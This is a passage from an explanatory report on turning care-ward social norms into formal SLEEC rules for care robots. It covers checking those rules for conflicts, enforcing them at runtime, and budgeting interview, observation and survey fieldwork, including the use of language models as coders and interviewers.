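- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Written like this, each combination of circumstances leads to one outcome, and the team can ask staff and residents about each outcome. Some residents may well disagree with the last one. The researchers also had to separate two meanings of "tells". In the original wording, the user tells the robot to open the curtains and the robot tells the user why it can't. The first "tells" means "asks" and the second means "says", and a program needs a separate term for each.

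### Three rules that look reasonable

These are three of the rules for ALMI, arranged by their parts:

| Rule | when | then | unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, then RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | – |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents, then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

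R3 protects the autonomy of someone who has slipped, isn't hurt and doesn't want an ambulance. Each rule seems sensible by itself, and workshop participants might well approve all three in a few minutes.

Suppose that the user falls, refuses help, and a minute later the smoke alarm goes off.

| Minute | What happens | Under R2 | Under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot finds the user on the floor and she refuses help | – | No call until minute 4 |
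| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | The robot must call by minute 3 | No call |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire call passes | Too late to comply | No call |
| 4 | The ban ends | A minute too late | The robot may call |

Under the limits in the table of rules, the robot must break a rule if the alarm sounds during the first two minutes after the refusal, because the two minutes allowed for the fire call fall entirely within the ban. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can still comply by calling between minutes 4 and 5, although nobody would want it to wait.

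The paper is inconsistent about these limits. Its table gives four minutes for the ban, as above, but its text gives three and describes a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. With a three-minute ban, a strict conflict would arise only if the alarm sounded in the first minute after the fall. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but in a real project someone would have to check which number the users had agreed to.

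### Checking the rules against each other

A person can find a clash among three rules by hand. For longer lists, Calinescu and colleagues describe two kinds of software. One translates the rules into a formal language for describing processes over time and compares them in pairs. It finds conflicts like the one above, as well as rules that add nothing to another rule. The other translates the whole set into logic.

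Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, set out the logical version. A trace is a sequence of events with their times and the values of the measures at each point. Let L(Rules) be the set of all traces that obey every rule. If L(p) is the set of traces in which the robot achieves some purpose p, the rules are over-restrictive for that purpose when

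L(Rules) ∩ L(p) = ∅

A robot may be unable to achieve its purpose without breaking a rule. In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave her within 15 minutes of calling. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't meet a requirement to stay with her for half an hour.

Rules can also allow too much. A concern c is something undesirable that could happen, and L(c) is the set of traces in which it does. The rules are insufficient when L(Rules) ∩ L(c) is not empty. Prohibitions a team learns in interviews are a good source of concerns. For example, if nurses don't discuss one patient's results in front of another, the team can enter "the robot announces a patient's delivery while another patient is in the room" as a concern, and the software looks for a sequence of events in which the robot does this without breaking any rule.

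ALMI's R3, a rule meant to respect a person's wishes, turned out to be too restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so humanAssents is false and the robot treats her silence as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call emergency services for an unresponsive person on the floor. Read literally, R3 lifts the ban after four minutes, but it doesn't then require the robot to call.

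### A repair that changes the norm

To solve both problems, Calinescu and colleagues revise the exception in R3. The ban now applies only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent, and it lasts one minute instead of four.

The first change needs a new capability, userResponsive. The robot could ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response. This check will sometimes fail, especially with people who answer slowly or quietly. If the robot missed their answer, it would call an ambulance for somebody who had said no.

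Shortening the ban makes room for the fire call, but it affects every fall, and very few falls coincide with a fire. The robot previously had to respect a refusal for four minutes, and it may now call against the user's wishes after 61 seconds. The people who agreed to four minutes may have had a reason, such as the time it takes to get up with the help of a chair, so the stakeholders should review the new limit. The process calls for resolving such problems with the people concerned, but this step would be easy to skip when the software has reported a technical fault and a smaller number clears the report.

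The stakeholders would probably ask why the robot can't respect a refusal for four minutes but call at once if there is a fire. The notation makes this awkward because, as Feng and colleagues define it, the robot evaluates a rule's exceptions when the trigger occurs, which for R3 is when it finds the user on the floor. An alarm that sounds a minute later comes too late to lift the ban. But Calinescu and colleagues, describing how to build the rules into the robot, say that the fire rule takes priority over the ban. If the robot has this priority, the ban can stay at four minutes, and the priority should then appear in the rules that stakeholders read as well as in the program.

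The repair doesn't seem to remove every conflict either. Suppose the alarm sounds first and the robot, as R2 allows, still hasn't called a minute and a half later, when the user falls and refuses help. The call is due within half a minute, but the new ban lasts a full minute. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm will never face this conflict, but the rules permit it to wait.

### From the rules to the robot

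At the fourth stage, engineers connect each event and measure to the robot's sensors and actions, train the robot on examples of both following and breaking the rules, and add guardrails that block or trigger actions while it runs. At the fifth stage, they verify a model of the design against the rules.

In one design from the ALMI example, engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The verification software produced a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching pasta ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and another two to get the user's assent and call, a total of five minutes when R3 allows four. A demonstration in which the user fell while the robot was idle would not have revealed the fault.

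### Translating a field note

The ALMI rules come from principles and a pair of use cases. A rule can also come from fieldwork, as in this illustration. The carers whom Hornecker and colleagues observed announce the moment when a lifting machine raises a resident, with a "So!", a short pause and "Now going up". Suppose a robot does the lifting in the invented care home, with a carer beside it, and that the staff there confirm that they expect this warning of each other. The rules might be:

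```
L1  when LiftRequested then AnnounceLift within 2 seconds
    unless carerAnnounced
L2  when LiftRequested then not StartLift within 3 seconds
L3  when LiftRequested then StartLift within 6 seconds
    unless residentUneasy then AskCarer
```

L1 and L2 together guarantee at least a second between the robot's announcement and the movement. The defeater in L1 keeps the robot quiet if the carer has already given the warning, and L3 leaves the decision to the carer if the resident seems uneasy.

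The software should find a fault here if the team enters "the robot lifts an uneasy resident" as a concern. L3 requires the robot to ask the carer but doesn't forbid it to start lifting while it waits for her answer. The team would have to add a fourth rule and decide how long the robot should wait.

There is no rule for the small adjustments that carers make without comment.

### What the rules leave out

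**Timing.** A carer pauses for as long as the resident needs that day, while the robot pauses for a second. The team can take that figure from recordings, but it will be an average over people who differ. Conditions can also change after the robot checks them. If the carer starts to speak just after she presses the button, carerAnnounced was false at the trigger, so the robot speaks too and the resident hears two voices at once. Calinescu and colleagues describe a larger mismatch, in which people may only need to renew their consent every few days or weeks, while a robot's sensors and decisions run in fractions of a second. Somebody has to specify how often the robot should ask.

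AnnounceLift is the same event whatever tone of voice the robot uses. Verification can show that the robot spoke in time, but not that its voice was decisive on the way up and soothing on the way down. A team can record the carers' voices and keep the recording with the rule. The team will also need to play the recording to residents, because a familiar voice from a machine might frighten some of them.

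**Discretion.** Carers in the Weimar home adapted their explanations to the resident and the day. Defeaters could cover each case only if a carer updated the robot about every resident every day. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Often the best a rule can do is pass the decision to a person, as L3 does. But if the robot asks too often, the carer will start to answer without checking.

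It is easy to write a condition such as residentUneasy into a rule, but a robot may have no reliable way of sensing it. The same is true of "this patient has just had bad news", and even of ALMI's userOccupied. Somebody watching television may or may not mind an interruption, and only fieldwork will show which activities count as occupied. Where sensing fails, staff can supply the information, for instance by turning a sign on the door that the robot can read, but this gives them another task, which they will sometimes forget.

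The rule also omits the evidence behind it. The interviewer learned that Maria took a student outside and told her off, and why she did so, but the rule is only "do not enter". Each rule should have a number that links it to the field notes, interviews and recorded dissent. If the routine changes two years later, staff can then check whether the reason still applies.

### Force and prevalence

A SLEEC rule covers only part of Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm. Its trigger and conditions express the context, and its response expresses the action. It does not record the norm's community, prevalence or force, except that "then" prescribes an action and "then not" prohibits one, so a rule that staff would merely frown on breaking has the same form as one that protects a life.

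Interviews and field notes are poor sources for the missing values. An interviewer can ask a nurse whether people frown on something or forbid it, but learns only how that nurse ranks it. An observer may see a single reprimand in a month, and can't tell from it whether the norm is strong or the person who gave it was tired. A short survey of the people the robot will work among can give a number for the whole ward, provided its questions come from the fieldwork.

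Suppose the software reports that "knock before entering" clashes with "do not wake a sleeping resident". It can't determine which norm should give way. On Malle and colleagues' scale of force, the people in the invented home rate knocking 0.5 on average and letting residents sleep 0.9, so the sleep norm becomes the defeater of the knocking rule. The team should check each group's ratings before relying on the average. If residents rate knocking 0.9 and staff rate it 0.2, the average of 0.55 matches neither group's view, and the question should go back to the workshop.

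The team should list two separately named prevalence figures beside the rule: the share of people who endorse the norm, from the survey, and the share who follow it, from an observer's counts.

### How well the checking tools work

Feng and colleagues tried their software on nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that helps people to dress, a robot that assists with triage in an emergency department, and a drone that looks for diseased trees. Eight stakeholders wrote 233 rules in total. For each system, one or two people with a technical background worked with one to four without, and they wrote between 15 rules (for the drone) and 39 (for ALMI). Each system's rules had between 4 defeaters and 39 (for the dressing robot).

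After the groups had reviewed their rules by hand, the software found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. It also raised 6 concerns that the stakeholders rejected as spurious. Since most of the problems were gaps, 60% of the changes added a rule. Some of the gaps led the stakeholders to discuss norms. For example, they had to decide whether it is bad if patients can disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. A checker that prompts such discussions is useful even if people then leave the rules unchanged.

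The total number of problems is uncertain. The categories add up to 68, the abstract of the same paper gives 62, and Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. Who the stakeholders were matters more for a ward. They were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, all co-authors of the paper, with no nurse, care worker or resident among them. The study shows that specialists from outside computing can write such rules and understand what is wrong with them, but night aides may find the notation harder or have less patience with it.

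The 2025 paper describes an improved version of the tool, with an editor that catches typing errors and completes words. Stakeholders had complained that the old version listed the value of every measure at every moment, even measures irrelevant to the problem. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, the old version showed 15 measures and the new one shows 3. Four people tried both versions, each on different systems. The table gives the time each took to understand and fix one problem. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is presumably minutes.

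| Problem | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, ALMI | Psychologist 6.27, doctor 1.50 | Software engineer 2.42, philosopher 2.36 |
| Conflict, driver monitoring | Software engineer 3.51, philosopher 3.39 | Psychologist 2.49, doctor 1.15 |
| Insufficiency, health monitoring | Psychologist 6.46, doctor 3.30 | Software engineer 2.69, philosopher 3.10 |
| Insufficiency, forest drone | Software engineer 5.82, philosopher 4.26 | Psychologist 2.45, doctor 1.29 |

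All four people were faster with the new version. But the doctor fixed the ALMI conflict with the old version in less time than either person who used the new one, so differences between people are about as large as the difference between versions. With four participants, we can say only that the new version probably helps. Kolyakov and colleagues measured speed but didn't ask anyone else whether the repaired rules were good.

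### Help from language models

The checking software treats the names of events as symbols without meaning, so it misses contradictions that are obvious to people. If one rule has the robot mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another has it send the user a warning, the software treats these as unrelated actions. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest how the capabilities are related, and GPT-4 identified this contradiction. Because models make mistakes, a program then removes suggestions that are logically inconsistent with one another, and the stakeholders review the rest. The review matters most for local knowledge, since a model may treat "day room" and "lounge" as the same place when on this ward they are at opposite ends of the corridor.

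A language model can also explain a conflict once the software has found it. The software reports a conflict as a list of events and time steps, which few nurses would want to read. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) used a model to turn these reports into a short description of the situation with two suggested repairs. They tested this with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to fix four planted conflicts in each set of rules. Each group fixed two conflicts without the model and all four with it, which took one group 12.5 minutes and the other the full 25.

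Both groups worked with the model first, then without it on a different set of rules. Practice should have helped them the second time, which makes the result more convincing, but they may also have been tired by then. Participants found the explanations helpful, though the model sometimes got the syntax wrong.

The test counted a conflict as resolved when the software no longer reported it. By that measure, cutting the ban on emergency calls from four minutes to one fully resolves the conflict. When a model offers two ready-made repairs, people are more tempted to accept one without asking whose norm it changes. A team could require anyone who accepts a repair to write down what the robot will now do differently, and to whom.

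### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Once the rules have passed every check, the robot still has to follow them as it moves. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors the robot's situation, works out which rules apply, and directs the robot accordingly, overriding its earlier plans if necessary. Since the rules are separate from the rest of the software, a team can change them while the robot is in use, which suits a home that plans to review its decisions after three months.

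The scenario is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, with nine rules about training, meals and data. For example, if a patient prefers privacy, the robot closes the door before a training session, but if the room is too warm, it asks permission to keep the door open. Four academic experts reviewed and improved the rules in interviews, and one proposed a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. All four work in computing and had published on SLEEC rules. The researchers did not interview any patients or staff.

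In 750 simulated situations, the program chose the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The researchers derived the expected actions from the same rules, so the result shows that the program follows the rules as written. It is not evidence that the rules suit patients.

Under one of the nine rules, if a patient isn't ready to eat at mealtime, the robot reminds them, unless they are asleep, in which case it wakes them gently, unless they are in the dreaming phase of sleep, in which case it informs a nurse, unless they are at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, in which case it alerts the nurse. In the formal version, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too, so a patient who is awake and at risk would get only a reminder. Calinescu and colleagues appear to use a different convention, in which the last exception that holds decides. The robot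 would then alert the nurse, as a nurse reading the rule would probably expect. A team should write out every combination of circumstances, as with the curtains, and ask staff about each one.

The test on a real humanoid robot was much smaller. It covered one rule, about encouraging a patient who does too few repetitions, and the robot carried out the right actions. De Sanctis and colleagues had not yet implemented time limits on that robot, so it could not have enforced the two-minute fire call or the pause before a lift.

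## Counting the cost and choosing a mix of methods

In the test by Kolyakov and colleagues, people apparently needed only minutes to understand and repair a faulty rule. Finding the norm behind a rule takes much longer, and the time depends on the method. In the listing study by Malle and colleagues, 80 people typed norms for up to four minutes each, about five hours in total. The study of one care home by Hornecker and colleagues took a two-month internship and ten more researcher-days, or about 400 hours at eight hours a day.

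| Study | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, listing study | About 5 hours of answers from 80 online workers |
| Singapore interviews on assistive robots | 16 to 24 hours with 16 nurses |
| Georgadarellis and colleagues | 53 hours of observation in five areas of a hospital |
| Ramirez-Nethersole | About 70 hours in a nursing home |
| Hornecker and colleagues | About 400 hours in a care home |
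| Cornell Tech workshops | Up to 42 hours from each of 22 volunteers, or 924 in all |

The five hours are the respondents' time and leave out designing the survey and merging the answers, while the 400 are the researchers' time. The listing study also covered eight places that its respondents knew in general terms, while the Weimar team covered one home in depth. Hours per norm would be a fairer measure, but none of these teams counted norms in a way that would allow it.

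### How many people to interview

Suppose a norm has a probability p of coming up in any one interview. If the interviewees are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n people mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of a mention in one interview | 6 interviews | 12 interviews | 22 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 68% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 90% |
| 25% | 82% | 97% | over 99% |
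| 50% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the listing study, norms at the bottom of the top ten had a p of about 15%. At that value, a team needs 15 interviews for a 90% chance of hearing the norm at least once.

The probability p is the chance that someone mentions the norm, which can be far lower than the share of staff who hold it. Everybody on a ward may agree that staff shouldn't discuss a patient's results in the lift, but only one nurse in ten may think to mention it. Better questions can therefore replace many interviews. If the interviewer asks about the lift and p rises from 10% to 30%, seven interviews are about as likely to reveal the norm as 22 were before. Using simulated populations, Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, found that the number of interviews needed depended more on the average chance of observing each code than on the number of codes. He also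 found that choosing informants for what they are likely to add is much more efficient than choosing them at random.

### How many people to survey

Interviews of this size are poor at measuring prevalence. With a random sample of n people and a true share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

This gives ±25 percentage points for 15 people and ±5 for 400. If the ward has only 30 staff, 15 of them are half the population, and the margin shrinks by a factor of √((30 − 15) / (30 − 1)), to about ±18. That is still too wide to tell a norm that a third of the staff endorse from one that half of them do. If 24 of the 30 answer a short survey, the margin is about ±9, and if all 30 answer, there is no sampling error left. (People can still misunderstand the question.)

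Recruiting 400 people online costs little, but the ±5-point margin describes how close their answer is to that of the population they came from, and they didn't come from the ward. Suppose 90% of the ward's staff would object to a robot in the medication room, but half of online workers guess that it would be fine. The online survey would then put the share who object at about 50%, give or take five points. Recruiting 4,000 people would narrow the margin but leave the estimate about 40 points too low.

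A few insiders can be enough to identify some norms. *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006) discusses consensus theory, a mathematical account of how much agreement among informants reveals about shared knowledge. By its calculations, as few as four people can give very accurate answers, with a confidence of .999, if they know the subject well. Guest and colleagues point out that one wouldn't need many people to learn the local mayor's name, and the same is presumably true of learning where the night staff put the linen trolley. But the theory assumes that there is one right answer, so it won't help where nurses and aides hold different norms.

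It also assumes that people answer independently, which colleagues don't quite do, because they trained together, work the same shifts, and may compare notes after the first interview. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people from each team and ρ is how much more alike teammates' answers are than those of people on different teams, from 0 to 1. If 15 interviewees come from five shift teams, three from each, and ρ is 0.3, their answers carry about as much information as those of nine independent people. The margin widens from ±25 to ±32 points, before any adjustment for the small ward.

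The consequences can be worse when the team is trying to find norms. If a norm exists only on the night shift and all twelve interviewees work days, the chance of hearing about it is close to zero, whatever the formula gives. Some of the dependence also arises because staff have corrected one another, which is what the team is looking for. The remedy is to spread the interviews across shifts and roles and to talk to people separately, so that any agreement the team finds existed before the interviews.

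### When further interviews stop paying

Few teams use these formulas. Most interview until they reach saturation, and several researchers have measured when new themes stop coming up.

Guest, who later led the Durham comparison of focus groups and interviews, is cited most often for a 2006 study with colleagues. They used 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria about how women talk about sex and how truthfully they report it to researchers. They analysed the transcripts six at a time and noted when each new code appeared. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them (73%) in the first six interviews and 100 (92%) in the first twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more. The researchers concluded that twelve interviews are usually enough to learn what a fairly uniform group has in common, if everyone gets similar questions.

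They also checked how widely people shared each code. Twelve interviews had turned up 35 of the 36 most common codes but only about 82% of the least common ones. This matters for a robot because a rule for calling a nurse when a patient's drip runs out may come from a single interview and still be one of the most important on the list.

Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, criticised the earlier study for counting themes without asking whether the researchers understood them. They studied 25 interviews with patients of an HIV clinic in Atlanta about what kept people in treatment. The first interview produced 53% of the 45 codes, and the first nine produced 91%. They then traced nine of the codes through all the interviews, recording each new aspect. Simple codes were complete early; the one for time, which covered matters such as travel and waiting,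 gained nothing new after the ninth interview. Disclosure, meaning whom patients told about their illness, had 13 aspects and needed 17 interviews, while stigma needed 24. Responsibility for one's own health was still gaining aspects in the last interview.

For a team studying norms, the aspects are roughly the exceptions, excuses and reasons. Most teams will hear "knock before entering" in the first interview, but they may need many more interviews before somebody mentions the resident who is deaf, the one who panics at a knock, and the hour after lunch when nobody knocks. These exceptions are the defeaters in a SLEEC rule, so a team that stops at nine interviews will probably have the rules but too few of their "unless" clauses.

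The Atlanta figures also show that the simple formula can overestimate how quickly codes appear. If every code had the same 53% chance of coming up in an interview, 99% of them would have appeared by the sixth. The actual figure was 84%, because the common codes come up right away and the rest are rare. Finding many codes in the first few interviews is therefore a poor guide to how many are still missing.

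The sample sizes given in later reviews are less settled than they look. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, collected 23 articles and found that studies with real data reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, or four to eight focus groups. Most of the data came from uniform groups, such as patients with the same illness. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, arrived at nine interviews or four focus groups for theme saturation, and 24 interviews or eight focus groups for meaning saturation.

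The results depend a lot on how researchers define saturation. Two of the articles in the 2022 review seem to use the same 40 interviews from Durham, but finding 90% of the codes took 16 interviews in one and 11 to 14 in the other. In a study of medical students, five interviews were enough in the original order and eight in a random order. The review also lists 14 interviews as the saturation point for a study of how doctors treat sore throats, but Hennink and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this study hadn't reached overall saturation in its 14 interviews.

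In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to the idea of saturation, at least for reflexive analysis. If themes come from the researcher's interpretation, the transcripts don't contain a fixed number of them to find. They consider the criteria in these experiments arbitrary, such as treating a theme as complete after three mentions, and think that many authors use the word "saturation" mainly to reassure reviewers. Other researchers have cited them as recommending at least twelve interviews for saturation, which they say they never did.

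The complaint about reassurance seems justified. In *Caring Stress Management*, a study of how Iranian nurses cope with stress, the researchers declared saturation after the 13th interview, held two more, and stopped. They reviewed each transcript as they went along, which is better than many studies do. Hennink and Kaiser describe a review of interview studies in health journals over 15 years, in which most articles gave no reason for their sample size. Of those that gave one, 55% appealed to saturation, and none of these backed up the claim with what the researchers had done in their own study.

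The objection about interpretation has less force for norms than for topics like nurses' feelings about robots. Whether aides scold a colleague who walks in without knocking doesn't depend on how a researcher reads the transcript. So a count of new norms per interview is informative, as long as the team says what it counted. But stopping rules can end the interviewing too early. Hennink and colleagues describe one that starts with ten interviews and ends after three in a row bring nothing new. If five norms were still missing, each with a 10% chance of coming up per interview, there would be about a 21% chance that none came up in three interviews.

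Saturation also applies to one group at a time, as FHI 360's *Exploring the parameters of “it depends”* notes, so reaching it with twelve nurses doesn't mean reaching it with cleaners. On a ward with 30 staff, hardly any role has twelve members, so it is sensible to interview everybody in the small roles and use observation and a survey to catch what the interviews missed.

### A budget for one ward

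Suppose the ward has 16 nurses, eight aides, three physicians and three cleaners. The team interviews 15 staff (five nurses, four aides and all the physicians and cleaners) and five patients or relatives. If each staff member interviewed has a 15% chance of mentioning a norm, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 15 will mention it.

| Task | How the hours arise | Researchers' hours | Participants' hours |
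|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 20 of 45 minutes, and as long again for arranging them and making notes | 30 | 15 |
| Transcription | 15 hours of recordings, 4 hours of typing for each | 60 | – |
| Coding the interviews | 3 hours for each of 20 transcripts; a second person codes 7 of them | 81 | – |
| Observation | 12 sessions of 3.3 hours, and as long again for writing up | 80 | – |
| Coding the field notes | 2 hours per session | 24 | – |
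| Workshop | 3 hours with 14 people, two facilitators, 24 hours to prepare cases and return results | 30 | 42 |
| Survey | 10 minutes for each of 30 staff, 20 hours to write, test and analyse it | 20 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **325** | **62** |

Some of these figures come from published studies. The Atlanta interviews lasted about an hour. In *Perceptions and Practices of General Practitioners towards Oral Cancer*, a study of 14 Australian family doctors, interviews lasted 17 to 43 minutes because the doctors were busy, so 45 minutes is probably optimistic for physicians and about right for nurses. The length of the observation sessions is the average from Georgadarellis and colleagues' study. The figure of seven transcripts follows Guest and colleagues, who checked agreement between coders on every third interview. The three-hour figure is the length of a Cornell Tech session.

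The other figures are assumptions. Four hours of typing per hour of speech is a common rule of thumb, and coding, writing up and preparation could easily take half or double the time shown. A team should time itself on the first two interviews and correct the table.

The total is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Transcription and coding take half of that time, but teams often plan only the hours on the ward. The budget excludes the ethics application, the weeks of waiting for access, the conversion of norms into rules, and the return visits once the robot is there. Two return sessions in the first days, two after a few weeks and two later would add about 40 hours.

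Getting participants' time depends more on the ward's goodwill than on money. At the $40 an hour that Stegner and Mutlu paid for interviews, 62 hours come to $2,480. But two thirds of those hours fall in the workshop, when the ward has to release several people at once and cover for them. If a manager refuses any part of the study, it will probably be the workshop. Splitting it into a short meeting for each group and one joint session would make cover easier to arrange, and the separate meetings are useful anyway.

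### Shorter fieldwork

Observation is the obvious place to save time. Rapid ethnography compresses fieldwork into days or weeks. The team narrows its questions beforehand, visits at the busiest times, sends more than one observer, and relies on a few well-informed insiders to explain what it sees. The 53 hours in New England were already closer to rapid ethnography than to the internship in Weimar.

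How much the team loses by making a short visit depends on how often the things it wants to observe happen. Even a short visit is enough to see where staff park the trolley, which doors stand open and who carries what, because these are visible every day. Corrections are rarer. If staff visibly correct a breach of some norm about once in every 40 hours on the ward, and these corrections come at random, an observer who stays for T hours has a 1 − e^(−T/40) chance of seeing at least one. That is 28% for four sessions (13 hours), 63% for the 40 hours in the budget, and almost 100% for a two-month internship. Sending two observers to different corridors doubles the hours, but it doesn't give either of them time to become a trusted colleague, as the Weimar intern did.

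Interviews can make up for some of this. A nurse who answers "When did someone last come in when they shouldn't have?" is drawing on months of experience, so an hour with her can cover more rare events than an hour of observing the corridor, though she will remember them as neater than they were. A good compromise is to interview first, pick out the ten or so norms that a robot's behaviour depends on, and spend the short fieldwork on the places and hours where people would break them.

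Rushing the work is most harmful after the robot arrives, because opinions can keep changing for months, as they did in Helsinki. If the team can run only six sessions at this stage, it should spread them out.

### Language models as interviewers and coders

Language models could reduce the desk work. Software can draft the transcripts, and a person who knows the ward can correct them against the recording. If correction takes an hour and a half per hour of speech, transcription drops from 60 hours to about 22. A model can also code all 20 transcripts while people code only a part of them as a check.

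To check the model's coding, the team should have two people code seven transcripts independently, as it would have done anyway, and compare the model's codes with theirs. The benchmark is how closely the two people agree with each other. Guest and colleagues reached an overall kappa of 0.82 and discussed every code that scored 0.5 or less.

A high kappa can hide a model's failure to find exceptions, which is the error that matters most here. Suppose human coders label 200 statements as 60 rules, 50 reasons, 20 exceptions and 70 views of robots. The model gives the same labels, except that it labels 12 of the 20 exceptions as rules. It agrees with the coders on 188 statements, or 94%. Chance agreement is 0.297, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.297) / 0.703, or about 0.91, which is higher than the human coders' kappa in the 2006 study. Yet the model has missed 60% of the exceptions, and a robot built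 on its output would treat each of those as an unconditional rule. The team should therefore report how many of the human-coded exceptions the model found, and have a person read every passage about an exception or an excuse.

It also helps to have the model quote the sentence behind each code, since a simple program can then confirm that the sentence is in the transcript. This check catches invented quotes but not misreadings. A model trained on a great deal of text about how hospitals ought to work may code a night aide's "we don't knock" as a lapse when it is the norm of the night shift.

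Coding the interviews takes 52 hours instead of 81, with 42 hours for two people to code each of seven transcripts and ten for reading exceptions. Including the time saved on transcription, the team saves about 67 hours, or a fifth of the budget. The saving is worthwhile, but the interviews, observation and workshop take as long as before.

Having a model conduct the interviews could allow more of them for the same money. It could talk to all 30 staff, including the night shift at three in the morning, and ask follow-up questions, which a questionnaire can't. If each person has a 10% chance of mentioning a norm, the chance of hearing it is 96% with 30 interviews, compared with 79% with 15. Some people may also be franker with a machine. Researchers on sexual health already use computer-administered interviews to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, and Guest and colleagues asked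 the women in their study about this method.

On the other hand, a model hasn't stood in the corridor and seen the trolley in the wrong place, so it has less to ask about. It may accept a tidy answer that an experienced interviewer would doubt, or suggest an exception that the nurse confirms out of politeness. A resident with dementia needs a person who notices when she is tired. Aides who fear the manager will want to know who can read the conversation, and they may not be reassured to hear that the hospital's software supplier can. Patients' details will come up too, so the hospital has to agree to where the recordings go.

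A team can cheaply test whether a model's interviews are good enough for a given ward by randomly assigning ten staff to a human interviewer and ten to the model, using the same guide, and comparing how many norms, exceptions and concrete incidents each set contains. Ten per group is too few to detect small differences, but it would reveal whether the model collects only what is in the manual. Until somebody has done this, the model is safest in a second round, following up on points that a human interviewer raised.

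### Choosing a mix

| Aim | Method | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| List the norms that bear on a task | Individual interviews | About 12 in a large role, everyone in a small one |
| Find exceptions and reasons | Interviews about particular occasions | Up to 24, more for contested norms |
| Find norms that nobody thinks to mention | Participant observation | Weeks |
| Check whether staff follow a norm | Observation, with device counts where they exist | At least 40 occasions per norm and shift |
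| Measure endorsement and force | Survey of the people the robot will work among | Everyone on the ward |
| Compare many wards | The same survey on each ward | Everyone on the chosen wards |
| Settle a conflict, or agree on a norm where none exists | Workshop with a secret ballot | At least two people per group |
| Learn what the robot has changed | Repeated observation | Three visits over several months |

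The 40 occasions are a compromise. They give a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points for a norm that half the staff follow, and about ±9 for one that 90% follow, which is enough to distinguish a norm that people follow from one they only claim to follow.

How much of this work a team does should depend on the risk. A robot that carries laundry to a cupboard can learn from its mistakes, and staff will tell it when it is in the way. A team whose robot enters bedrooms at night or hands out drinks to people who may choke needs the full budget.

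For a small project, with one ward, a low-risk robot and about 80 hours of one researcher's time, a reasonable order is:

1. Read the manual and list the situations the robot will meet (4 hours).
2. Interview six people from different roles and shifts, taking notes instead of transcribing (12 hours).
3. Observe four sessions, one of them at night, at the places the interviews pointed to (26 hours with notes).
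4. Send all 30 staff a one-page survey on the norms found so far, ending with an open question about what is missing (10 hours).
5. Hold a 90-minute meeting on the cases where people disagree (12 hours).
6. Write the rules, show them to the staff, and correct them once the robot has run for a few weeks (16 hours).

Six interviews have only a 47% chance of revealing a norm that one person in ten would mention, so the survey's open question is important for finding less common norms.

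A large project, such as a delivery robot for a hospital group with 80 wards, should start the same way on two or three contrasting wards. At 325 hours each, three wards take about 975 hours, or two months for a team of three. The team should transcribe and code these interviews fully, place one observer as a working intern on the ward where the robot will come closest to patients, and hold a second round of interviews to ask each group about anonymous claims made by the others. It should write the survey only after these steps.

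The team should also avoid spreading the survey thinly across wards. A random sample of 400 staff gives the hospital group a figure within ±5 points, but it includes only five people per ward, and the margin for any one ward of 30 is about ±41. The overall figure is enough for rules that are the same everywhere. For norms that differed between the first three wards, the team has to survey everyone on each ward before the robot goes there, and hold a workshop where the answers split. The survey therefore has to be repeated for every new ward, and takes about five hours of staff time each time.
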